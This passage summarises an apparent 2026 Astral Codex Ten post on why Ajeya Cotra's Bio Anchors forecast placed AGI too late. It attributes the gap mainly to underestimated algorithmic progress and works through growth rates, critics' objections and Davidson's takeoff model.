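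*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives Cotra a good deal of credit for her forecast. She correctly expected AI to improve mainly through larger training runs, and her estimates of spending and the price of computing were fairly close. But most forecasters now expect AGI well before 2050, and the post attributes the difference between their forecasts and hers mainly to one of her inputs.

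### The growth rate that Cotra missed

Cotra expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, using Epoch AI's data as compiled by John Crox in 2025. Algorithms account for most of the gap. Cotra expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but by Epoch AI's measure the gain was 3.0-fold.

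The post describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10^12. At a constant yearly growth factor g, crossing it takes 12 / log₁₀ g years:

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, and 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected spending growth to slow.

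The same calculation shows how much each error mattered. Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.3 gives the growth she expected in raw computing, about 2.8-fold a year. The measured growth in raw computing was 3.6-fold, which matches her forecast for effective compute by coincidence.

| Raw computing, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
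|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (expected) | 1.3 (expected) | 3.6 | 22 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (expected) | 4.7 | 18 |
| 2.8 (expected) | 3.0 (measured) | 8.3 | 13 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the algorithms brings the date forward by nine years, while correcting only the raw computing brings it forward by four.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained later image classifiers until each performed as well as AlexNet had in 2012, and found that by 2019 doing so took 44 times less computing, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI.

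That adjustment made her forecast worse, but the main problem was the task used to measure progress. Even at the paper's unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, the sum above would give 18 years, still far from 12. The task, matching AlexNet, was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found the simplest savings. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that algorithms can seem to improve ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one.

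Yudkowsky came close to identifying this in 2021. He pointed out that if the computing needed for a task halved every two to three years, as Cotra assumed, algorithms had become only about fifty times more efficient since 2006, when Hinton's group trained its deep belief network. He did not believe that anyone could reproduce modern AI with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing. Cotra replied in the comments that her rate described what a good team could do if it worked on one task for several years and could buy all the computing it needed. She thought such a team could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computing.

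If algorithms improved by the measured factor of 3.0 a year, fifteen years of progress would be equivalent to about 14 million times as much computing. That number is not literal, because an improvement in algorithms doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in hardware. The chess experiments showed that old methods stop benefiting from more computing at some point. The measured rate also describes recent language models and may not last.

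Two other critics questioned Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that her forecast depended on Moore's law, but also mentioned that her rate for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, thought that algorithms would improve faster and that Cotra should have used a range for this input instead of a single value. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a range might have exposed the problem, but it probably would not have helped much. The halving times in the evidence Cotra cited ran from 13 to 36 months, which give 17 and 22 years in the calculation above. The measured halving time is seven or eight months, well outside the range in her evidence.

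The brain estimates also contributed little to the final date. Astral Codex Ten finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with rounds of hours to days, barely changes the result. The anchors matter even less when compute grows faster. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about three years, compared with 10 to 15 years at the rates Moravec and Bostrom assumed. Someone who guessed that AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3 would have reached the same date without studying the brain.

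In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten discusses dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s and treats 2030 as plausible but not established. The post's conclusion that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late therefore compares one forecast with others. Sarma and colleagues find the same weakness across the field, which has no forecasts with known outcomes to calibrate against.

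The corrected growth rate is based on measurements, so it holds no matter when AGI arrives. The post's assumption that AGI requires twelve orders of magnitude more computing than was used in 2020 is still a guess. At 10.7-fold a year, AI developers covered about half of that increase between 2020 and 2026. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will have required an increase of only about eight orders of magnitude, or several thousand times less computing than the post assumes, and the lower anchors will look better. If growth continues at this rate and AGI still hasn't arrived by the late 2030s, the guess was too low.
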